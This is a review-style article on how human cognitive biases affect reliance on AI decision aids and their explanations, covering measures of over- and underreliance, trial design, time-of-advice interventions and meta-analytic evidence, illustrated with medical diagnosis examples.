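# Reducing Human Cognitive Bias in the Use of AI Explanations: Design Techniques and the Evidence

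## How people misjudge AI advice and its explanations

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer to a case and leaves the final decision to a person. Banks use it for loan applications, and hospitals use it for diagnosis. Designers often add explanations, hoping that people who can see the reasons for an answer will notice when it is wrong. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. People who work with these systems still accept many wrong answers, and in several well-known experiments explanations did little to prevent this.

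Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic aid to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. For each patient, the aid gives a recommendation, either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and it is right for 80 out of 100 patients. Ideally, the doctor would accept the 80 correct recommendations and overrule the 20 wrong ones, but she doesn't know which are which. If she accepts them all, she makes 80 correct diagnoses. If she catches 8 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrules 4 of the 80 correct recommendations, her team accuracy (the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help) rises to 84%. If she catches the same 8 errors but wrongly overrules 12 correct recommendations, it falls to 76%, which is worse than the 80% the aid would have achieved alone.

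*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses "overreliance" to mean agreeing with a wrong recommendation and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a correct one. It reports that overreliance is the more common error in experiments.

An explanation is whatever the aid displays about why it gave its recommendation, or about what speaks for each diagnosis. The common kinds are these:

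- Feature importance marks the parts of the input that weighed most in the output, for instance with a heat map over the lower left lung.
- Similar examples are earlier patients with comparable X-rays, each with a confirmed diagnosis.
- A counterfactual gives a small change that would have flipped the recommendation: with a normal temperature, this patient would have come out as "no pneumonia".
- A rule links a condition to a result: fever above 38.5 °C and a clouded patch on the film, therefore pneumonia.
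- Stated confidence is a figure such as "87% confident", which offers no reasons at all, though many experimenters count it among the explanations.

Real interfaces combine different kinds of explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. The interface gave figures for two features of each substitute the simulated AI proposed, the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity of flavour. One version also showed a line about the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain.

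### The biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement. The usual explanation, which goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that biases come from heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort and mostly work. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (Kliegr and colleagues, 2018) says that biases arise when people apply a heuristic in an environment that does not suit it. Kliegr and colleagues think this is likely to happen when people read the output of a machine-learning model, because doing so is so unlike the tasks to which the mind is adapted.

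Calling a judgment biased assumes a norm of rationality that it departs from. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that such a norm always exists, as Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025) note in *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, a review of work in human-computer interaction (HCI). His objection has some force here. If a doctor is right in only 70 of 100 cases on her own and the aid is right in 80, she does better by accepting everything it displays. It would be odd to call that policy irrational, even though it leaves 20 patients with the wrong diagnosis.

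Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. The doctor commits an error of commission when she prescribes antibiotics because the aid's output is "pneumonia", although the blood test in the file points to a different diagnosis. She commits an error of omission when she doesn't look for a second problem on the film because the aid raised no alert about it. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti draw on found the bias stronger when people are cognitively overloaded and when the output is hard to verify. High accuracy also strengthens the bias, because people stop examining a system that is nearly always right.

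Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer or number a person sees. For example, a doctor who sees "pneumonia" on the screen before opening the X-ray starts from that diagnosis and adjusts too little. The AI's early performance can also be an anchor. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, described by Boonprakong and colleagues, people who learned about an explainable system's strengths early on tended to make more errors with it.

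Confirmation bias leads a doctor to interpret an AI's explanation to fit what she already believes. If she suspects pneumonia from the patient's cough, she may take a heat map over the lower left lung as proof, although the highlighted patch might be an old scar. If she suspected heart failure instead, she might dismiss the same map as a glitch. The bias can therefore cause overreliance or underreliance, depending on whether the AI agrees with her. Romeo and Conti link it mainly to users who are very sure of their own judgement and know little about how the AI works.

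The illusion of understanding, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, is people's belief that they understand something better than they do. After a week of seeing an AI aid's heat maps, a doctor may feel that she knows how it reads a film but still fail to predict its output on the next one. This is harmful because someone who thinks she knows where a system goes wrong has less reason to check it elsewhere.

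Overconfidence in one's own skill can lead people to rely too little on AI advice. Its best-known form is the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who lack competence to overestimate their ability. A junior doctor who is right in 65 of 100 cases but believes she is right in 85 will think she has good reason to overrule an aid that is right in 80. Teaching her to distrust the aid would make her decisions worse. In a study covered by the Boonprakong review, He and colleagues found that people who overestimate themselves tend to rely less on AI advice.

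Several of these biases look identical to an observer. A log can show that a doctor agreed with a wrong recommendation, but not whether she deferred to the machine, started from its answer, or already believed the same thing. The difference matters because the remedies differ. Writing down a diagnosis before she sees the aid's answer keeps that answer from anchoring her, but it also gives her a view of her own to defend.

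### Why explanations do not stop overreliance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the hope that explanations help people spot an AI's wrong answers by revealing bad reasons. Earlier studies had reported gains from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the people it helped. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy. The 2020 study therefore used an AI about as accurate as its participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so any accuracy gained when the AI was right could be lost when it was wrong.

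The explanation itself may be part of the problem. It can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computed, or it can lack robustness, so that two nearly identical films yield different heat maps. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) points out that machine-learning researchers have mostly studied these defects while other fields studied the human ones, and argues that the two can overlap. A doctor cannot correct an unfaithful heat map by paying closer attention to it. But people also overrely on AI advice when the explanation is sound, and the literature offers two main accounts of why.

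The dual-process account divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). Buçinca and colleagues argue that designers of explainable systems tacitly assume users will work through each explanation analytically. That takes effort, and every new case brings another explanation, so people instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and act on that. The mere presence of an explanation improves this view. For example, a doctor sees a crisp heat map beside every answer in her first week, finds that most of the answers are right, and concludes that the AI is good. By the third week, seeing a heat map is enough to reassure her, and she doesn't check what it highlights, even when it marks the patient's pacemaker instead of signs of disease.

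Experts are susceptible too. Buçinca and colleagues grant that expertise depends largely on quick pattern matching, but it can also lead experts astray. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys in which the rate of diagnostic error in medicine is around 10–15%, with 75% of those errors attributed to cognitive factors. If the dual-process account is right, improving an explanation's content will achieve little by itself, because hardly anyone reads it. Something has to interrupt the habit of quick acceptance, and cognitive forcing functions are steps in the decision designed to do this.

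Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that people accept AI advice uncritically by default. People rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, for example, and they overrule a voice assistant that has misheard them. The group's cost-benefit account holds that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, largely without noticing. They can engage by solving the task themselves or by checking the AI's answer. Relying on the AI takes no effort but leads to occasional errors.

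Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor's aid is wrong for 20 of 100 patients, and that a proper check of each answer takes three minutes and exposes half of the errors. Checking all 100 answers takes her 300 minutes and finds 10 errors, or one every half hour. If an explanation cut each check to 30 seconds, she would find one every five minutes. But if checks still took three minutes and the aid were right for 95 patients, each error would take two hours to find, and she would understandably stop looking. Her decision also depends on her own estimate of these quantities. If she believes the aid is right 99 times in 100, she will skip checks that would have been worthwhile.

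The account could explain why AI explanations did not reduce overreliance in these experiments. In one reading-comprehension task, verifying the AI's written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In a task about food, the AI's explanation was a list of ingredients, and estimating and adding up the calories in each took about as much effort as guessing the total from the photograph. When checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation doesn't make engagement easier, so there is no reason to expect less overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations will help more when tasks are harder and explanations are easier to verify, and their maze-solving experiments supported this prediction.

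The dual-process and cost-benefit accounts seem to overlap. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves describe cognitive forcing functions as a change in costs, and if people weigh costs and benefits unconsciously, a decision not to check is hard to tell from a habit of not checking. The accounts differ on what to fix first. A designer following the dual-process account would start with how people approach the explanation, while one following the cost-benefit account would start with how much work the explanation saves them.

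In Romeo and Conti's review, harder verification is associated with more undue trust, which fits the cost-benefit account. But the review also reports that simplistic explanations may reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. This is a problem for the account if easier explanations are supposed to reduce that trust. Both findings can probably hold because an explanation can be quick to read but impossible to check. For example, "Fever, cough, shadow on the film" takes a second to read but gives the doctor no way to tell whether the shadow is a scar. It makes the aid look more competent without making errors easier to find.

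### How the field has studied the problem

Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How cognitive biases affect XAI-Assisted decision-making*, made the first attempt at an overall map of biases and explanation methods. They started from 285 papers and kept 37 that reveal cognitive biases in explainable systems. For each they noted the explanation method, the users and the type of task. Brand (2023), in a summary with the same title, adds that the 37 date from 2008 or later and that the reviewers counted 53 biases in them. The map has four relations:

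- Biases and habits of mind affect how designers build explanation methods. People expect an explanation to be a conversation, for example, which favours interactive tools.
- Biases distort the user studies that evaluate explanations. A participant's tastes and prior knowledge colour the verdict, and so does change blindness, the failure to notice that a picture has changed.
- Explanations can reduce some biases. The main example is inflated expectations before use, which an explanation can bring down by reminding people of the system's limits.
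- Explanations can make other biases worse, with overreliance, underreliance or misapplied explanations as the result.

Distorted user studies are the most serious concern for evaluators. If people like an explanation for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of their decisions, evaluators who rely on a satisfaction survey will choose the wrong design. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

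Where a paper did not name a bias, the reviewers identified one themselves using taxonomies, surveys and general knowledge, so the count of 53 biases partly reflects their labelling and is not a count of demonstrated effects. This kind of map also doesn't show how often explanations help, or how much harm they do when they don't. Bertrand and colleagues in many cases prefer the term "explanatory heuristics" to "biases", because some of these habits are simply how people explain things to one another.

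Three years later, Boonprakong and colleagues published a broader review. They searched the main HCI venues for papers on cognitive bias published between January 2010 and May 2024, found 483 records and kept 127, almost half of them from 2022 onwards. Confirmation bias is the most studied, with 45 papers, though the search query included that phrase. Anchoring is second, with 21. Only 26 papers concern human-AI interaction, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Of the 26, 11 measure the effects of a bias, 7 try to reduce one, and 4 offer a way to quantify one.

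The literature that names the biases it studies is new and offers few remedies. Its terminology is also inconsistent. The reviewers merged 99 terms into 92 distinct biases and found 22 instances where a paper did not clearly define the bias it discussed. Most of the studies took place under controlled conditions, few looked at more than one bias at a time, and few asked whether a remedy still works in practice. One researcher did all the screening and coding and three others cross-checked it, so another team might get slightly different counts. XAI experiments with human participants are far more numerous than studies of named biases. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a preregistered systematic review of which cognitive processes such experiments examine, narrowed 26,290 records to 229 full texts. Much of the evidence on overreliance comes from experiments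 that did not study a named bias.

Nearly everything so far concerns an aid that gives one answer per case. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, suspect that people will misjudge advice more when it comes from chatbots built on large language models. Fluent prose may lead people to defer to a source that sounds confident, and a model that mirrors the user's beliefs may reinforce confirmation bias. These are research questions from a workshop proposal, which presents no new data.

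A designer who wants to reduce these errors first has to decide how to measure them. The designer then decides whether and when to show the recommendation, what form the explanation should take, and whether and how to make the doctor reason before accepting the advice. The designer also has to choose what warnings, accuracy figures and training to provide with the aid, and which doctors and cases should get the intervention.

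## Measuring the bias and testing a remedy

For tasks with two possible answers, evaluators can express overreliance and underreliance as rates:

- Overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Underreliance rate = correct recommendations overruled ÷ all correct recommendations

Experimenters often report simpler measures, such as how often people followed the AI or what share of their decisions was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. All 10 decisions are right if she accepts the 7 correct recommendations, but only 4 are right if the 7 she accepts include the 3 wrong ones. Accuracy alone can also be misleading, because it may rise just from people accepting more recommendations, whether right or wrong.

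Under a common definition, a person relies on an AI appropriately when she agrees with it where it is right and disagrees where it is wrong. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations have rarely led people to do this. A single score for appropriate reliance can also hide which of the two behaviours changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the gain came from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

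### What the person thought first

Neither rate shows whether the AI influenced the doctor or she would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask the person to answer once before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterwards. They leave out every case in which the first answer matches the recommendation, because agreeing with the AI in those cases is not evidence of relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also leaves out such cases.

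That leaves the disagreements, and Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios from them. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person starts wrong and switches to a correct recommendation ÷ all cases where she starts wrong and the recommendation is correct
- Relative self-reliance = cases where she starts right and keeps her answer against a wrong recommendation ÷ all cases where she starts right and the recommendation is wrong

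Names for these outcomes vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, lists the labels that different schemes give to each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Switching from a wrong answer to the right one after correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Comparing overreliance figures across papers therefore requires checking the definitions first.

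Asking people for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their own first guess. In many workplaces, by contrast, the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Asking for a first answer can also serve as a remedy, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it as a cognitive forcing function in their 2021 experiment. To test how an aid performs when its advice appears immediately, an evaluator can instead have a separate group answer the same cases unaided. This shows which cases people tend to get wrong by themselves, but not which individuals changed their minds.

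### When less overreliance means more errors

Suppose the doctor's aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. Her first answer is wrong in 30 of those 80, and she switches to the correct recommendation in 24 of them. In the 20 cases where the aid is wrong, her first answer is right in 12, and she keeps it in 5. If she always keeps her answer when the aid agrees with it, she gets 79 cases right: 50 where the aid agrees with her, 24 where she switches, and 5 where she keeps her answer despite the aid. Without the aid, she would have got 62 right.

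The hospital now adds a remedy, perhaps a warning that the aid makes mistakes. She keeps her correct answer in 9 cases instead of 5, but she switches to the correct answer in only 18 instead of 24.

| Measure | Before the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 24 of 30 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 5 of 12 (42%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Overreliance rate | 15 of 20 (75%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
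| Underreliance rate | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Team accuracy | 79% | 77% |

Reporting only overreliance would make this remedy look successful. Averaging the two ratios would also make it look successful, because their mean rises from about 61% to 67.5%. That average is misleading because it gives 12 cases the same weight as 30.

The doctor has become better at choosing which advice to follow, but she now follows the aid too seldom. Before the remedy, she sided with the aid in 31 of the 42 disagreements and was right in 29 of the 42. If she had picked those 31 at random, she would have been right in about 25 on average. With the remedy, she sides with the aid in 21 and is right in 27, where random picking would average 21. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and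 the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Its reanalysis of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. People in that experiment already followed the AI about as often as they should, but they needed help recognising when to follow it.

A short formula shows when a remedy pays for itself. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *g* be the gain on cases the AI gets wrong, meaning the increase in the share of them that the person decides correctly. Let *l* be the loss on cases the AI gets right, meaning the fall in the corresponding share. Wrong recommendations make up 1 − *a* of all cases and correct ones make up *a*, so:

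net change in team accuracy = (1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

In the example *g* is 4 out of 20, or 0.20, and *l* is 6 out of 80, or 0.075. The net change is 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.075 = −0.02, the two points that went missing. Setting the expression to zero gives the largest loss that a remedy can afford:

*l* = *g*(1 − *a*)/*a*

A remedy may help people catch more of an AI's errors but also make them reject more of its correct recommendations. If the AI is 80% accurate, the remedy breaks even when the percentage-point drop in correct recommendations accepted is a quarter of the percentage-point rise in errors caught. At 95% accuracy, the tolerable drop is one nineteenth of the rise. With an aid that makes 5 errors per 100 patients, a remedy that helped the doctor catch one more error would have no net benefit if it also made her wrongly overrule one of the 95 correct recommendations. Remedies that make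 people generally more suspicious will have trouble meeting that standard, especially as the AI gets more accurate.

The formula counts all errors equally, which a hospital may not want to do. The remedy above prevents 4 errors and causes 6, so it is still worth having if the prevented errors do, on average, more than 1.5 times as much harm as the new ones. That could be true if it mostly prevents missed pneumonias and causes some unnecessary antibiotic use.

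Real experiments show such trade-offs. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some interventions, such as cognitive forcing functions, reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The trade-off can also run in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These intervals are too wide to use the figures in the break-even formula with much confidence.

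### Weight of advice

Many decisions end in a number. For these, researchers usually measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the AI agrees with the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. It is negative when people move away from the advice and greater than 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers often clip these values to 0 or 1, which can pull the average towards the middle.

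A normalised version avoids the out-of-range values. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left between her final estimate and the AI's. The two versions give the same result when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's. But if the pathologist moves from 20% down to 10%, away from the AI's estimate, the plain formula gives −0.5 and the normalised one gives 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI.

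In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used both the normalised version and a regression to measure how far an AI shifts pathologists' estimates. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI's estimates, example images and the cells the AI had detected. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and considerably less accurate on the rest.

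The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The mean normalised weight of advice was 0.51. In the regression, which predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's, the pathologist's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Time pressure brought the two closer together:

| Condition | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
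|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 10-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

More experienced participants moved less towards the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it moved more.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.51 as moderate anchoring, partly because people in other studies move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But they also cite a benchmark on which moving 50% is the rational response to well-meant, independent advice, and by that standard the average pathologist gave the AI about the right weight. Splitting the cases by the quality of the advice is more informative. Pathologists gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, but they still moved towards bad advice.

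The study also counted reversals around a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side of the threshold ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. In 29, the AI moved a participant from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right or the participant had started out wrong. The share must be higher among judgements where the participant started out right and the AI was wrong, which is what relative self-reliance would capture. The 38 harmful reversals were split evenly between judgements made with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 each. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, although 19 cases are few to go on.

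Also, no group judged the images a second time without the AI, so nobody knows how many estimates near 25% would have crossed the threshold anyway after two weeks.

### When following wrong advice is a bias

Accepting every recommendation from a more accurate aid produces an overreliance rate of 100%, but according to Schemmer and colleagues, it is the best policy if a person cannot detect any pattern in the aid's errors. In the worked example, the doctor would get 80 of 100 answers right by siding with the aid in all 42 disagreements, more than she got with or without the remedy.

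The number of wrong recommendations people accept is therefore a good measure of harm, but it doesn't reliably measure bias. Accepting a wrong recommendation shows bias only if the person had information that should have made her doubt the recommendation, such as a blood test that contradicted it.

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians who have been trained to evaluate it (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations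 with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so if those errors did not lower scores on the other cases, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

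Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information of any kind would have this effect. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no arm without AI, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). We therefore cannot tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have unaided, or only missed the benefit of good advice.

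The objection changes little for a hospital deciding whether to deploy such a system, because a wrong diagnosis harms patients whatever led the physician to it. It matters more to someone designing a remedy. Lowering physicians' opinion of the machine might help if they believe the error because it comes from a machine, but not if they would believe the same text from a specialist. In that case, the designer should make the error easier to detect. An extra arm that attributes identical recommendations to a human specialist would help separate the two possibilities. The group's 2026 follow-up trial tested a remedy instead.

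### Building the trial

A trial of a remedy should have at least four arms: no AI, the recommendation alone, the recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and the same recommendation and explanation with the remedy added. Comparing the last two arms shows the effect of the remedy. The arm with the recommendation alone is needed because explanations can themselves increase overreliance, so a remedy may only undo harm that the designer could have avoided by leaving the explanation out. The arm without AI shows whether the aid helps at all. Evaluators should also report how accurate the AI would have been by itself, which takes no extra effort.

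*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the first three of these arms. The 102 online participants judged whether the fat content of photographed meals exceeded a given percentage. They were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with a simulated AI's recommendations and 74% when the recommendations came with explanations. Although accuracy was highest with explanations, accepting every recommendation would have beaten all three groups, because the AI was right 75% of the time.

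**Share of wrong advice.** Experimenters like to include many wrong recommendations because each one is a chance to observe overreliance. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who judges 24 meals will see only about one error. But the share of errors also affects whether a remedy appears to work. A remedy with a gain *g* of 0.20 and a loss *l* of 0.05 would raise accuracy by 7.5 points if half of the advice were wrong, as it was for one group in the Qazi trial, but would lower it by almost 4 points if the AI were right 95% of the time. Evaluators should report *g* and *l* separately so that others can estimate the effect using the accuracy of their own system. The estimate will still be approximate, since people change how much they rely on an AI as they learn how good it is.

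When the errors occur also matters, because an early mistake can make people sceptical of everything that follows. In one of their experiments, Buçinca and colleagues placed the errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for every participant and randomised which meals appeared there.

**Sample size.** Showing that a remedy reduces overreliance takes far fewer cases than showing that it does no harm. To detect a fall in overreliance from 75% to 55% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a trial needs about 85 decisions on wrong advice in each arm. To detect a rise in underreliance from 7.5% to 8.5%, it needs about 11,500 decisions on correct advice in each arm. If the advice is correct 95% of the time, that one-point rise roughly cancels the benefit of the 20-point fall in overreliance. Both sample sizes assume that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same doctor resemble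 one another, so the real requirements are higher. Qazi and colleagues planned for 25 physicians per arm to detect a difference of 8 points, and ended up with 22. A trial of that size can detect a large effect of wrong advice, but it would almost certainly miss the small increases in underreliance that determine whether a remedy is worth using.

**Multiple comparisons.** Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons. If nothing has any effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, six independent tests have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. Testing overreliance, underreliance and accuracy separately raises that chance further. The usual precaution is to name one main comparison before collecting data and apply a stricter threshold to the rest. Here, the main comparison is between team accuracy with the remedy and with the ordinary explanation.

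**Carry-over.** People change as they use an AI. They may stop checking it, learn to ignore its alerts or discover where it goes wrong. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose estimating four effects, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose that on one day in the third month of a trial, doctors who have never had the aid are right in 62% of cases, those who receive it for the first time that day in 79%, and those who have had it all along in 74%. Doctors who had it all along but lose it that day are right in 58%.

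- The immediate effect is the benefit of first use, 79 − 62 = 17 points.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, 74 − 79 = −5 points.
- The global effect is the difference between always and never having the aid, 74 − 62 = 12 points, which is also the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is what past use does to unaided work, 58 − 62 = −4 points.

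A trial that compared only permanent users with non-users would show the 12 points but not the deterioration. Switching the aid on and off at random from case to case means that the doctor's unaided cases come after aided ones. If the aid has weakened her skills, her poor unaided work then makes the aid look better than it is.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design they call a stepped double wedge. Some decision-makers use the aid throughout, some never use it, some start using it at staggered times, and some begin with it and lose it at staggered times. A simple comparison of two groups can estimate the global effect equally precisely with fewer decision-makers. An evaluator could use the same design to test a remedy, such as a warning. The habituation effect would show whether the warning still works after hundreds of patients, and the skilling effect would show whether decision-makers keep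 checking after it is removed.

### Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Asking people whether they trust or understand an aid may not show how much they rely on it, although it would be much cheaper than running such a trial. Reliance is a behaviour, and it often doesn't match trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust his bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is his best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice, and about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations.

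In the fat-content experiment, participants' ratings favoured the type of explanation that was less helpful when the AI was wrong. Participants given AI explanations saw two kinds, photographs of similar meals and lists of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. They trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, rating it 3.68 out of 5 against 3.44, and 63% preferred that version. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists.

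Another popular shortcut is the proxy task, in which people use the explanation to predict the AI's decision instead of making the decision themselves. When Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 183 people, participants predicted the AI's decisions with 64% accuracy for both kinds of explanation, so the results did not show the difference that later appeared in real decisions. Preferences were also reversed, with 62% favouring the AI that showed similar meals. This is probably because the proxy task requires people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can simply accept the AI's answer. Asking people to think aloud may distort behaviour in the same way. When 11 participants talked through the actual decisions in a laboratory, 8 preferred similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder, but this is a guess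 based on 11 people, mostly graduate students.

### Pooled evidence on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A doctor who is right in 62 cases unaided, 79 with AI and 80 if she lets the AI decide would fit this pattern.

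The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same AI accuracy and interface for different tasks, illustrates the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
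| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They found that explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and advised researchers to put less effort into studying them. That advice seems too strong because the differences between studies were very large, and an average over all kinds of explanations can be close to zero even if some help and others do harm.

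In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, screen and code the literature on generative AI, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. The broad pattern was the same, as people using AI did better by 0.53 than people alone but worse by 0.35 than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 results could contribute to the second figure, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, so coding errors may remain. The pipeline also excluded simple predictive models and AIs simulated by the experimenters, which left out a good part of the research on explanations.

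This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. The analysis was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. More importantly, because the comparison is with unaided people, the pooled figure can't show whether explanations helped people catch the AI's errors or merely led them to accept more recommendations from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

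## When to show the AI's advice

Changing when a recommendation appears is one of the cheaper things a designer can try, since the model and its explanations can stay as they are. Suppose the doctor opens the file of a patient with a cough, and the aid's recommendation is "pneumonia". The interface could display it at any of four points:

- At once, beside the X-ray. The risk of anchoring on the AI is highest here.
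- After a delay of, say, 30 seconds. If she spends the wait studying the film, she will have a hunch to compare with the recommendation. If she spends it answering a message, she will be as anchored as if there had been no delay.
- On request, when she clicks a button. She can look at the film for as long as she likes before clicking. A button also avoids pushing advice on people, who tend to resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. But a doctor who is confidently wrong has little reason to click.
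- After she has recorded her own diagnosis. The recommendation can't anchor her first answer, although she may still drop a correct diagnosis for a wrong one afterwards.

Answering first carries the opposite risk. A doctor who has written down "heart failure" may defend it even when "pneumonia" is right. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), trainee teachers responded to teaching scenarios either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who responded first were less easily misled by bad advice. A plausible reason is that they had their own plan to compare with the AI's. The paper acknowledges that committing to a first answer could also make people reject good advice, and the experiment did not measure which mechanisms were at work.

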